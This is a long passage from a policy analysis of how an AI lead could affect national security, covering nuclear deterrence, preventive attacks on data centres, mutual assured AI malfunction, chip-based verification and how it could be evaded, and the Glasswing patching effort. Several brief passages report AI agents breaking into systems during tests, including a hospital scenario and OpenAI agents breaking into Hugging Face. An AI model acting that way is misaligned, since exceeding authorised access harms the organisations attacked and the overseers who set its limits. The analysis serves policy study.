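Light and radar barely penetrate seawater, so navies mostly have to find submarines by listening for them, and the quietest submarines are hardly louder than the sea around them. AI can pick out a faint sound, but only if a sensor was close enough to record it, and the searching navy has to keep track of every submarine at once. China's submarines are noisier than America's and have to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Pacific. An American lead in AI would therefore put China's submarines at risk long before a Chinese lead did the same to America's.

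Mobile missile launchers are probably more vulnerable. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, and the US Air Force's own survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any. AI could speed up the search because it is good at finding vehicles in large numbers of images. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour, analysts need an hour to find it in a picture, and a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. By then, the launcher could be anywhere within about 11,300 square kilometres. An AI that found it in one minute would cut the area to about 1,300. That is still far more than one warhead can cover, because the launcher can keep moving during the missile's flight, which AI can't shorten. The attacker would need to keep tracking the launcher with drones or satellites and steer the missile in flight, and the defender could respond with tunnels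 and decoys.

The attacker also has to destroy nearly all of the launchers. If it has an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, its chance of destroying all of them is about 37%.

Missile defence would have to deal with the survivors. The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors against long-range missiles. If it fired four at each warhead, it could engage 11. AI might help tell warheads from decoys, but a much bigger defence needs thousands more interceptors. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's suggestion that robot factories could produce them. Building the factories would take time, satellites would probably detect them, and a rival might find it cheaper to build more warheads.

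Command networks are the hardest to judge. Nuclear forces need to detect an attack and transmit orders, and a cyber attack on either ability could prevent the launch of undamaged missiles. The Modern War Institute warns that AI systems are increasingly integrated with nuclear command, control and communications, which may create new openings for an attacker. Rudd reportedly said that Mythos broke into "almost all" of the classified systems it attacked. Nobody has said publicly what those systems were, but the remark is a reason not to dismiss the danger. However, an attacker can't rehearse on the real network without risking discovery, and one unexpected update could close the way in. Nuclear powers also prepare for the loss of communications, as Britain does by having its submarines carry sealed orders from the prime minister.

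None of these methods has to be perfect if they work together. Suppose a first strike destroys 95% of a rival's 300 warheads and missile defence stops 80% of the rest. The three that get through would still be a catastrophe for the attacker, but its leader might persuade himself that the damage was bearable, or the rival might fear that he would. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could revive the idea of a disarming first strike, which mutual vulnerability has discouraged since the late 1950s.

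Predictions of this kind have a long history. According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, two leading scholars warned in 2006 that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending, and repeated the warning 17 years later. No nuclear power has attempted a disarming strike on another in that time. This doesn't prove the scholars wrong about the technology, because a leader may decline to risk such a strike even when it has become more likely to succeed.

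AI can also help the side that is hiding. Amadori and colleagues, drawing partly on RAND's *AGI's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), list "fog-of-war machines", which make battlefield information untrustworthy, among the weapons that advanced AI might provide. They present these weapons as an advantage for the leader, but a weaker state could use fog-of-war machines to fill an attacker's images and sensor data with false launchers. Its model would only have to be good enough to make the attacker unsure, even if it weren't the best available.

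The premise that AI will defeat nuclear deterrents is therefore the weakest of the four if the lead is only a matter of months. It becomes more plausible if the lead grows to many years' worth of progress. It is also more plausible against a small nuclear force, so North Korea's deterrent would be more vulnerable than China's, and China's more vulnerable than Russia's.

The remaining premise is that rivals can't stop the leader in time. They could steal the model, expand their nuclear forces or attack the data centres, so the official must then judge which of these a frightened rival would choose.

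### Three views, and what would support each

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises shows where people disagree. Each probability in the table is the chance that a premise is true if the premises above it are true. Both sets of numbers are invented.

| Premise | Sceptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| A lead of months becomes a large gap | 50% | 90% |
| The leader turns it into usable means in time | 40% | 80% |
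| Those means defeat nuclear deterrents | 10% | 50% |
| Rivals can't stop it | 50% | 70% |
| All four | 1% | 25% |

The believer and the sceptic disagree most about nuclear deterrents, where the believer's figure is five times the sceptic's. METR's assessment might raise the sceptic's estimate for the first premise from 50% to 80%, but that would raise their overall estimate only from 1% to 1.6%. Even a 1% chance would deserve some government attention, given the stakes, but it wouldn't justify treating every new model as a step towards world domination.

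People who expect a decisive lead are right that past technologies didn't improve themselves, so history may be a poor guide. Their view would gain support if Anthropic's speed-up rose well past twofold without more computing power, if other laboratories reported the same, and if Chinese models fell further behind even though their developers could read American papers and copy the outputs of American models. The strongest evidence would be a state suddenly becoming able to build interceptors, drones or sensors many times faster than before.

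Supporters of gradual diffusion, such as Ding, agree that AI can change the balance between states, but they expect the change to take years or decades and to favor the country that uses AI most widely. Their view would gain support if a state with second-best models outperformed the leader in military exercises or productivity growth. If Ding is right, Washington should worry more about the low rate of AI adoption in the United States than about Kimi K3. A Stanford ranking cited by The Cipher Brief put the United States 24th in adoption, at 28%, against 61% for Singapore.

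In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect people and institutions to keep control of it. In 1899, almost two decades after the first commercial power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took another 20 years to reach half. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will also spread slowly, because building useful products and reorganising work around them takes time, especially where mistakes are dangerous. It would support their view if businesses and armies kept changing slowly even when excellent models were cheap, and if losses from cyber attacks stayed close to their earlier trend.

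All three views are compatible with steadily rising benchmark scores, so a new record gives an official little reason to favour any of them. By the end of 2026, the best evidence on research speed supported the view that expects a decisive lead, while the evidence on productivity and military adoption supported the other two. An official could reasonably expect a lead to matter within months in cyber operations, over several years in conventional forces, and much later, if at all, against a large nuclear arsenal. The estimate for conventional forces would probably prove wrong first, because it depends on organisations staying as slow as they have been, and AI agents can already do some of the software work that slows them down.

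## How rival states may react, and what could reassure them

Governments react to what they believe rivals can do, so even a false claim by a company can change how they act. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq largely because of weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had. Saddam Hussein had let some doubt about them persist, partly to deter Iran. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by the research organisation RAND, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends less on how close a country is to an AI breakthrough than on what the other side's leaders believe and expect.

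Chinese officials have particular trouble checking an American company's claims. They can't ask the company for a version of its model without safeguards, and they have less independent testing to read since CAISI stopped publishing. They also may not distinguish the company from the US government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on the Chinese reaction to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The research found that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Chinese officials may therefore read an announcement written for customers as evidence of what the US military can do.

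A rival that thinks the leader is about to pull away may also conclude that waiting is dangerous, because preventing this will be harder in six months.

### Racing, spying and sabotage

The mildest reaction is to spend more. A study described in a newsletter from RAND compares the choice facing Washington and Beijing to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. If racing alone is worth 4 to a country, both going slowly is worth 3 to each, both racing is worth 1, and going slowly alone is worth 0, then each country races. But if its leaders come to think that racing is dangerous in itself, so that racing alone is worth only 2, each would prefer to go slowly as long as the other does too, though neither can see what the other is doing.

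Two contributors to the RAND collection disagree about whether a fast race is dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest risk of miscalculation comes from a long period in which nobody knows who has which capabilities, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger because it makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but in 2026 the US government published less as the race got faster, which combined the uncertainty Kreps fears with the speed Brundage fears.

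China might also decide not to race for first place. Mueller points out that it could let the Americans do the expensive pioneering work, then copy the results and try to use them better than the Americans do. China's leaders would then have a reason to protect American research from disruption, since they would be relying on it.

Espionage would matter more under that strategy. Besides stealing, spies can reassure their own government, for example by reporting that a model failed most of its tests. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that China will follow American AI closely and competently. If so, Chinese leaders may sometimes know more about a company's claim than most American officials do.

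American officials face the same problem in reverse. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants first heard that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI usually means AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. The participants then heard that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted direct government support. They focused on how the government could find out what was really happening in both countries.

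Sabotage ranges from corrupting a training run to cutting a data centre's power. It is tempting because the victim may not know who did it, or even that anyone did, since a failed training run can look like bad luck. The same uncertainty means that an ordinary accident at a company could look like an enemy attack.

### When would a state go to war over AI?

A preventive attack is one that a state launches to stop a rival from becoming more powerful later. In a simple calculation, it looks worthwhile if

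q × s × D > C

Here q is the probability that the rival will otherwise gain dominance, s is the probability that an attack would stop it, D is the harm of being dominated and C is the cost of attacking. If D is 100, C is 30 and s is 50%, an attack looks worthwhile only when q is above 60%. The leaders have to estimate q, and a false claim raises their estimate as much as a true one would if they believe it.

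An attack on a data centre might delay a rival's AI programme by a few months and convince the rival that it needed the technology more than ever. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964 but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

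*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), examines three ways such pressures could lead to war. They judge the probability low in absolute terms. They also find that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats the second finding.

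The calculation suggests why this might be so. A state that already has AGI knows what it can do, may have better weapons, and may be better protected against retaliation. If its losses from attacking were 10 instead of 30 and its chance of success were 80%, the threshold for q would fall from 60% to 12.5%. The leader, for now the United States, would then be more tempted to attack. Chinese planners can make the same calculation, which gives them a reason to worry about an American lead even if they don't expect Washington to use it for conquest.

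James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND collection, doubts that a leader would plan a nuclear first strike just because AI had made it more likely to succeed, since nobody could test the plan beforehand. He thinks the danger is greater in a severe crisis or the first days of a war, when each side fears that the other is about to strike. Officials should therefore worry more that a company's claim could cause a war if it arrives during a confrontation over Taiwan than if it arrives in a calm period.

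Mueller groups the ways to discourage an attack into three approaches, which correspond roughly to the terms of the calculation. Hardening and duplicating data centres lowers s. Threatening retaliation raises C, provided the victim can tell who attacked. Reassurance lowers q or makes the expected outcome less frightening. These approaches can conflict, because a state that makes its AI projects impossible to stop also makes them more alarming. RAND's 2026 "AGI Rideout" strategy leans towards hardening. It recommends making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter enemy AI, without slowing American progress.

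### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recommend something close to the opposite, in which every state's most dangerous projects stay exposed to attack. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Their argument goes as follows:

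1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could overpower all the others. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger.
2. Rivals can't rely on a promise that it would use the system peacefully, so they will see the project as a threat to their survival.
3. They are able to stop it. Frontier data centres are huge and hot, security at most AI companies is weak, and the supply chain for chips is fragile.
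4. They will therefore threaten to interfere, starting with espionage and moving up to covert sabotage, open cyber attacks on power or cooling, missile strikes on data centres and, finally, wider hostilities.
5. Each state knows that its own bid for dominance would meet this response, so none of them makes one.
6. To keep the arrangement stable, states explain to one another what would provoke each level of response, build data centres away from cities, avoid hardening them against attack, and agree to inspections.

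Comparing MAIM to nuclear deterrence can mislead, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after it has been attacked, whereas a state practising MAIM acts before its rival's project succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that this difference makes some standard worries about deterrence irrelevant, and that the threat can work even if the victim would never learn who had sabotaged it.

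**Unclear red lines.** A deterrent threat has to make clear what the other side should avoid. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a co-author of RAND's response to MAIM, objects that there is no obvious point in AI development at which to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do research on new AI systems fully autonomously, is such a point. They add that a vague threat can still work. The United States has never said exactly which cyber attack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has brought down its power grid.

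The recursion is clearly defined, but a rival would struggle to detect it. Even with Anthropic's confidential data, METR could give only a wide range for how much AI was speeding up research there. A Chinese analyst with satellite pictures and a few intercepted messages would have to guess. Estimates of how long the rival would have also differ. One critic thinks a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if inspections let them see further ahead.

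**Hidden or dispersed data centres.** AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that MAIM could fail if states can't observe each other's progress well enough. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a frontier data centre is too large and gives off too much heat to bury easily, and that a state that tried would lose time and money and reveal its intentions.

MAIM works well against the training of a model, but less well once training ends. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. Bombing the data centre a week after training ended might destroy none of the copies. States that rely on MAIM therefore have a reason to attack early, when their evidence is weakest.

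**Escalation.** RAND's critics also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state that gives up its project loses what it would lose in an attack, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid one. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to a state and the project costs 10. If sabotage would only end the project, continuing is worthwhile until the chance of sabotage reaches 90%. If the attack would also do other damage worth 50, that threshold falls to 60%. A threat of greater damage deters better, but it also makes war more likely if deterrence fails.

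Hendrycks and Khoja concede that premature attacks are a danger but attribute it to the race, since frightened states would consider sabotage whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. They argue that an agreed set of warnings would make the response less chaotic. Even a state determined to continue would have to spend money on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

"Superintelligence Strategy" is probably right that states would consider sabotage anyway. But if the warnings and inspections aren't put in place, MAIM mainly contributes a justification for attacking, which could make matters worse. The theory is more convincing as a prediction of how a frightened rival might behave than as a policy governments could adopt in 2026 and rely on.

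### What Beijing has said, and the new channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Washington said both sides had agreed to the new term, while Beijing said it valued Washington's use of it, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and a Reuters report from the same week. But Beijing's own statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

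The difference in names is minor, but officials should read both texts because the governments may also have different ideas about what counts as an incident.

Chinese statements about particular models or American restrictions need the same scrutiny as a company's claims. A foreign ministry spokesman represents the government but mostly addresses foreigners. State media also have a domestic audience, and China Daily's October report that the gap with American models was narrowing suits a government that wants to look strong. Neither source reveals what Chinese intelligence has told Xi. If the army moved its missile launchers more often, or Beijing suddenly restricted its researchers' travel, that would be better evidence of alarm than a harsh press conference.

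An incident channel could be useful if an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital during a test that went wrong, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government. An early call could prevent that misunderstanding, but only if the company had told Washington what had happened, Chinese officials answered the call, and they believed the explanation. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart.

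The two governments set the next exchange for no later than November. An official can judge whether it achieved anything by finding out who attended, whether they agreed on a definition of an incident, and whether anyone has tested the line. Neither side can use the channel to check what the other says about its models, so it can help more with accidents than with fears about a growing lead.

### What one state could show another

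To reduce those fears, a state has to show something that would be hard to fake. There are four main possibilities.

| What a state could show | What it would detect or establish | What it would miss | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint in use | That breaking a promise would be costly or impossible | A later change of leader or of intentions | Pledges do; the strongest guarantees are only ideas |
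| Limits enforced in chips | Roughly where chips are and how much training they have done | Chips made or stored without the device | No, though some components do |
| Inspection of data centres | Large training runs at declared sites | Secret sites and copies of finished models | Satellites can find large sites; no treaty provides for inspection |
| Checks on research | Large secret programmes | Small experiments and ideas | The tools exist in other fields; no treaty applies them to AI |

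**Restraint in use.** Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince others that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. One way is to make promises that would be damaging to break, such as a public commitment that the president could not abandon without hurting his reputation. A stronger one is a "foreclosure guarantee", which would make the threatening action very difficult or impossible. They also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, and changing the rules on who in government may use the most powerful systems.

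A reputation for restraint has two serious weaknesses as a way to reassure rivals. First, protecting that reputation might seem trivial next to the rewards of dominance, so an aggressive state could act modestly until it had the advantage. Second, intentions change. A rival might trust the current president but not his successor, or might expect anyone to become more aggressive once he could win easily.

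Complete trust may not be necessary, though. The danger a rival fears depends on three things all being true: that AI can provide such an advantage, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would use it to destroy the rival. If Beijing gives each a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the overall probability is 12.5%. Lowering only the last to 30% reduces the overall probability to 7.5%. Modest reassurance might therefore be enough to keep the probability below the level at which a worried government would fight.

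Mueller notes that actions will matter more than statements. Whatever the merits of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models, a Chinese analyst could reasonably take it as a sign that Washington dislikes restraints on its own use of AI.

**Limits enforced in chips.** *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This processor could sign a statement such as "this model was trained with less than a certain amount of computing" without revealing anything else about the model. It could also block forbidden work. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secret signing key, so it could no longer sign statements.

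Rivals would have to trust the device. The NSA has long faced suspicion that it planted a weakness in an American encryption standard, and China would expect a similar weakness here. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a processor and that the chip would lock if the processors' results differed. They also propose detailed testing of a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If 1,000 devices were compromised, inspectors would have a 63% chance of sampling at least one. With 100 the chance would be about 10%, and with one it would be 0.1%. Sampling would therefore be fairly good at catching someone who needed many compromised devices to train a model in secret, but nearly useless against someone who wanted to smuggle a finished model out of the system, because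 that may take only one device.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the device is feasible, but several technical problems remain. Some chips can already encrypt the work they do, but commercial designs don't have to withstand a hostile state that owns the chip and can take it apart.

Barnett describes an inspection system in which states put all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and forbid training runs above a certain size. This is practical at present because most AI computing power is in relatively few places and a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips. However, the system would miss smuggled chips, and governments may refuse to let rivals into military data centres. A developer might also spread a training run over many small sites, each below the limit.

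Inspectors couldn't confirm that a state had deleted a dangerous model, because the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and a copy would fit on a portable drive. Inspection is therefore much more useful before a dangerous model exists than after.

**Checks on research.** A lasting agreement would have to cover research as well as computing, because limits on computing weaken as researchers find more efficient methods. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 after three years at the slower rate, or 28 after two years at the faster rate.

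*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, resident auditors and AI programs that read a company's code. Many of the 28 have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets a member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, though none has ever done so.

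Such checks would be most likely to find a large programme, because perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills and someone would notice if hundreds of them disappeared into a secret laboratory. Small experiments would be harder to find. Scher reports that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight advanced chips provide. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. The checks would also become less useful as AI systems took over research, since a government can copy those systems without recruiting anyone.

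### Why missiles were easier

Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles in front of each other's inspectors. American inspectors also spent years outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, checking what left it. This worked because missiles are large, come from known factories, and can't be restored once destroyed. A government also couldn't copy a missile and send it elsewhere electronically before an inspection. Inspectors could count missiles without learning much about how they worked.

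An algorithm has none of these properties, and a person can carry the idea behind it in their head. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the civilian and military uses of AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to examine a rival's economic and military secrets to distinguish the two uses. They propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" that makes military systems recognisable, for example with distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. This could help more with drones than with hacking, because the models that took over UK AISI's Zero Energy range were general-purpose commercial ones with no military label to check.

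Biological weapons are a closer precedent, because biologists, like AI researchers, use much the same equipment for legitimate and forbidden work. They are also a less encouraging one. The 1972 treaty that bans them has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union joined it while secretly running a programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

AI chips are the closest equivalent to missiles in arms control, because inspectors can count them and few factories can make the best ones. An agreement based on chips would be imperfect from the start and would weaken as training methods improved. But it could make a large secret training run slower and more likely to be noticed, which might give a nervous government enough time to ask questions before acting. Governments would have to start tracking chips soon, because each year of untracked sales adds to the number inspectors would later have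 to find.

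## Warning, patching and using the model

Once officials have judged a claim and what it means for rivals, they can warn the people at risk, help software makers fix the flaws the model finds, and use the model for government work, all without taking it away from anyone. They can justify warning and patching on weaker evidence than a ban, because most of this work would be useful even if the company had exaggerated.

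### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a three-page warning to company leaders. Its most quoted line is a forecast: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The six signatories included the acting director of CISA and the NSA's head of cyber security.

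The agencies asked organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security updates faster, deal with old systems that no longer get updates, limit who can log in to critical systems, and rehearse for a breach. They admitted that these five actions were "not new" but called them urgent. They also urged defenders to use AI themselves.

Most of this advice is sound whether or not the forecast is right, but the size of the risk still affects how much an organisation should spend. Suppose a hospital can isolate its oldest machines for $100,000 a year, which would halve its chance of a breach costing $2 million. If the hospital puts the yearly chance of a breach at 8% without isolation, isolating the machines saves $80,000 a year on average, less than it costs. If AI doubles the chance to 16%, isolation saves $160,000 and is worth the money. A hospital in this position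 needs a rough estimate of how much the risk has risen, which the agencies didn't give.

The statement names no model, test or attack. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* notes that it doesn't specifically cite secret sources either. Agencies have good reasons to protect secret evidence, but UK AISI had already published its results for Mythos, so the statement could have cited them without revealing any secrets. Readers also can't tell whether each of the six agencies that signed made its own assessment, so the signatures may not represent six independent opinions.

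The forecast is unclear about what will take months. CyberScoop took it to mean that advanced hacking capabilities would be broadly available to the public within the year, whereas Regan's CNN article, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, described models that could overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses. The agencies had written only that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said the warning underscored how close China was to matching American models, though the agencies' statement doesn't mention China.

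By early December, the forecast had held up well on capability. Two models had passed UK AISI's hardest cyber test, and the open-weight Kimi K3 had completed The Last Ones. There was less evidence that real attacks had changed as much, because the NCSC had seen no new class of attack.

A forecast this loose would have been hard to prove wrong. The agencies could instead have given a probability that an open-weight model would complete a named test by the end of the year. In September, the NSA (2026), the FBI and CISA issued a more specific warning that AI companies based in China were distilling American models on an industrial scale.

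The agencies also addressed the June warning to the people best able to act on it. Olivia Shen, of the University of Sydney, told CNN that small and medium-sized businesses that haven't invested in security would be "like sitting ducks", while large corporations already invest in it.

### Where repairs get stuck

To fix a software flaw, somebody has to find it, reproduce it and judge how serious it is, repair the program, and distribute the repair to every machine that runs it. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but the other steps still depend heavily on people.

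Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. The programme had about 50 partners in its first weeks and later grew to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. After a month, Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, but Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed in total.

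The figures are better for open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in it, and Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, has a copy of the early figures.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
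| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The May figure for possible flaws covers only Mythos Preview, while the November figure also covers other Claude models, so the row slightly overstates the growth.

Validation is the first bottleneck. By November, the six security firms Anthropic hired had reviewed about one in six of the possible flaws and confirmed 94% of those. But of the 6,009 confirmed flaws, only 1,862 had gone to maintainers. Anthropic says it has not yet reported many of the others because it lacks the capacity. It sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

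Patching is slower still. In the 23 weeks between the two dates, maintainers received about 150 reports a week and patched about 23 flaws a week. The backlog of reported but unpatched flaws tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At 23 flaws a week, maintainers would need almost four years to clear it, even if they received no new reports.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Some of the unchecked reports are false alarms, and maintainers repair some flaws without announcing it. The security company VulnCheck counted 202 repairs about five months into Glasswing. If its count is comparable with the dashboard's, roughly two-thirds of the repairs came in the last two months, and the pace was rising fast. VulnCheck put the share repaired at 0.8%, compared with 12% in the table, because it divided by all the findings, including those that nobody had checked or reported.

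A single fix doesn't usually take long to write. Anthropic said in May that maintainers needed two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, though at that stage the average could only include flaws they had patched quickly. Most of the delay comes from the backlog of reported flaws, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code were much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that can propose fixes, used it to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Paying maintainers and helping them write fixes would therefore probably do more good than finding flaws faster.

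The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the low patch count. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he complained that the company was refusing to release details and asking people to trust it, and he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The dashboard partly addresses the complaint about details, because by November it named dozens of flaws that outsiders could check. Thousands of others remained secret while software maintainers worked on them. UK AISI found Mythos ahead of older models, but it measured whole attacks more than the ability to find flaws, so Schneier could still be right about flaw-finding.

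Distributing a patch can be the slowest step. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, even if few people have installed it. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm hit more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier.

### The clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse by 2 July, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle and promised, without giving figures, to patch flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before".

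Gold Eagle's job is to check reports, decide which repairs are most urgent, and coordinate scanning so that several companies don't search the same program. In August CISA released software that screens incoming reports and removes duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Reports that pass go into VINCE, the system CISA already used to coordinate the disclosure of flaws. If five companies each report the same 100 flaws, removing duplicates saves maintainers from reading 400 reports, but they still have to write 100 fixes.

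SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes the clearinghouse as a way to coordinate companies, not to order them to fix flaws. At the launch, the administration hadn't said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The second omission is serious because attackers would have good reason to steal a central list of unrepaired flaws in American infrastructure. The experts cited in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

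Companies also have to trust it enough to share what they find. A 2015 law gives them some legal protection when they share information about cyber threats, but National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* noted in the summer that Congress had authorised the main protections only until 30 September 2026. Officials should check whether those protections still apply before asking a company for its findings.

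### The Pentagon and "all lawful purposes"

While Anthropic was giving Mythos to defenders, the Pentagon was trying to stop using the company's products. Their dispute began in January 2026 during negotiations over a $200 million contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack.

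In February the Pentagon moved to cut off Anthropic and to make its own suppliers do the same. In early March the administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* calls this unprecedented for an American company and compares it with the treatment of the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. Anthropic sued, arguing that the decision violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. By June there were two lawsuits, and two courts had issued contradictory rulings. There was no sign of a final judgment by early December.

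The case for the Pentagon's position is that Congress and the courts already decide what the armed forces may do, and a supplier shouldn't be able to add rules of its own. Commanders also need to know that a system will work when a war starts. Some defence officials said Anthropic's stance proved that the military couldn't rely on the company, which Anthropic denies.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that in a few cases AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". The law may also allow some uses only because legislators never expected them to be practical. For example, a government might lawfully buy records of people's movements, but until recently studying everyone's would have required an enormous staff. Congress should then change the law, as a supporter of the Pentagon could point out, but that could take years.

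The Pentagon was entitled to buy from someone else, and it chose to work with OpenAI. That deal later gained some safety clauses, so the Pentagon could evidently accept some limits, though the two companies may have wanted different ones. The supply-chain designation is harder to justify, because the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, kept using Anthropic's best model. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported this in the spring, while the department was arguing in court that the company's tools threatened national security. An official could justify finding a second supplier by arguing that the model is too useful to give up at once and Anthropic too unpredictable to depend on for long, but that argument doesn't justify telling contractors that Anthropic is dangerous.

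By June the Financial Times was reporting that the NSA used Mythos for offensive operations. According to Tom's Hardware, the newspaper's sources expected the model to help break into networks in countries such as China and Iran. They didn't know whether the Anthropic engineers working inside the agency took part in live operations or only adapted the model and explained how to use it.

In June the Pentagon's fear of losing access came true because of the government's own export-control order. On 19 June some NSA analysts learned that they would lose Mythos 5, though one of Defense One's sources thought the agency could still use earlier versions under older arrangements. According to an American official cited by The Economist's defence editor, the NSA's red teams also lost access, because their authority to use Mythos for a classified security test came through Glasswing, a company's early-access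 programme.

### The June memorandum

On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum on how the military and intelligence agencies should adopt AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave them several instructions that bear on the dispute:

- Several suppliers: by 3 October, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were to change their purchasing rules so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from more than one company.
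- Control: agencies must ensure that no company can disable a system they depend on, make it work worse, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.
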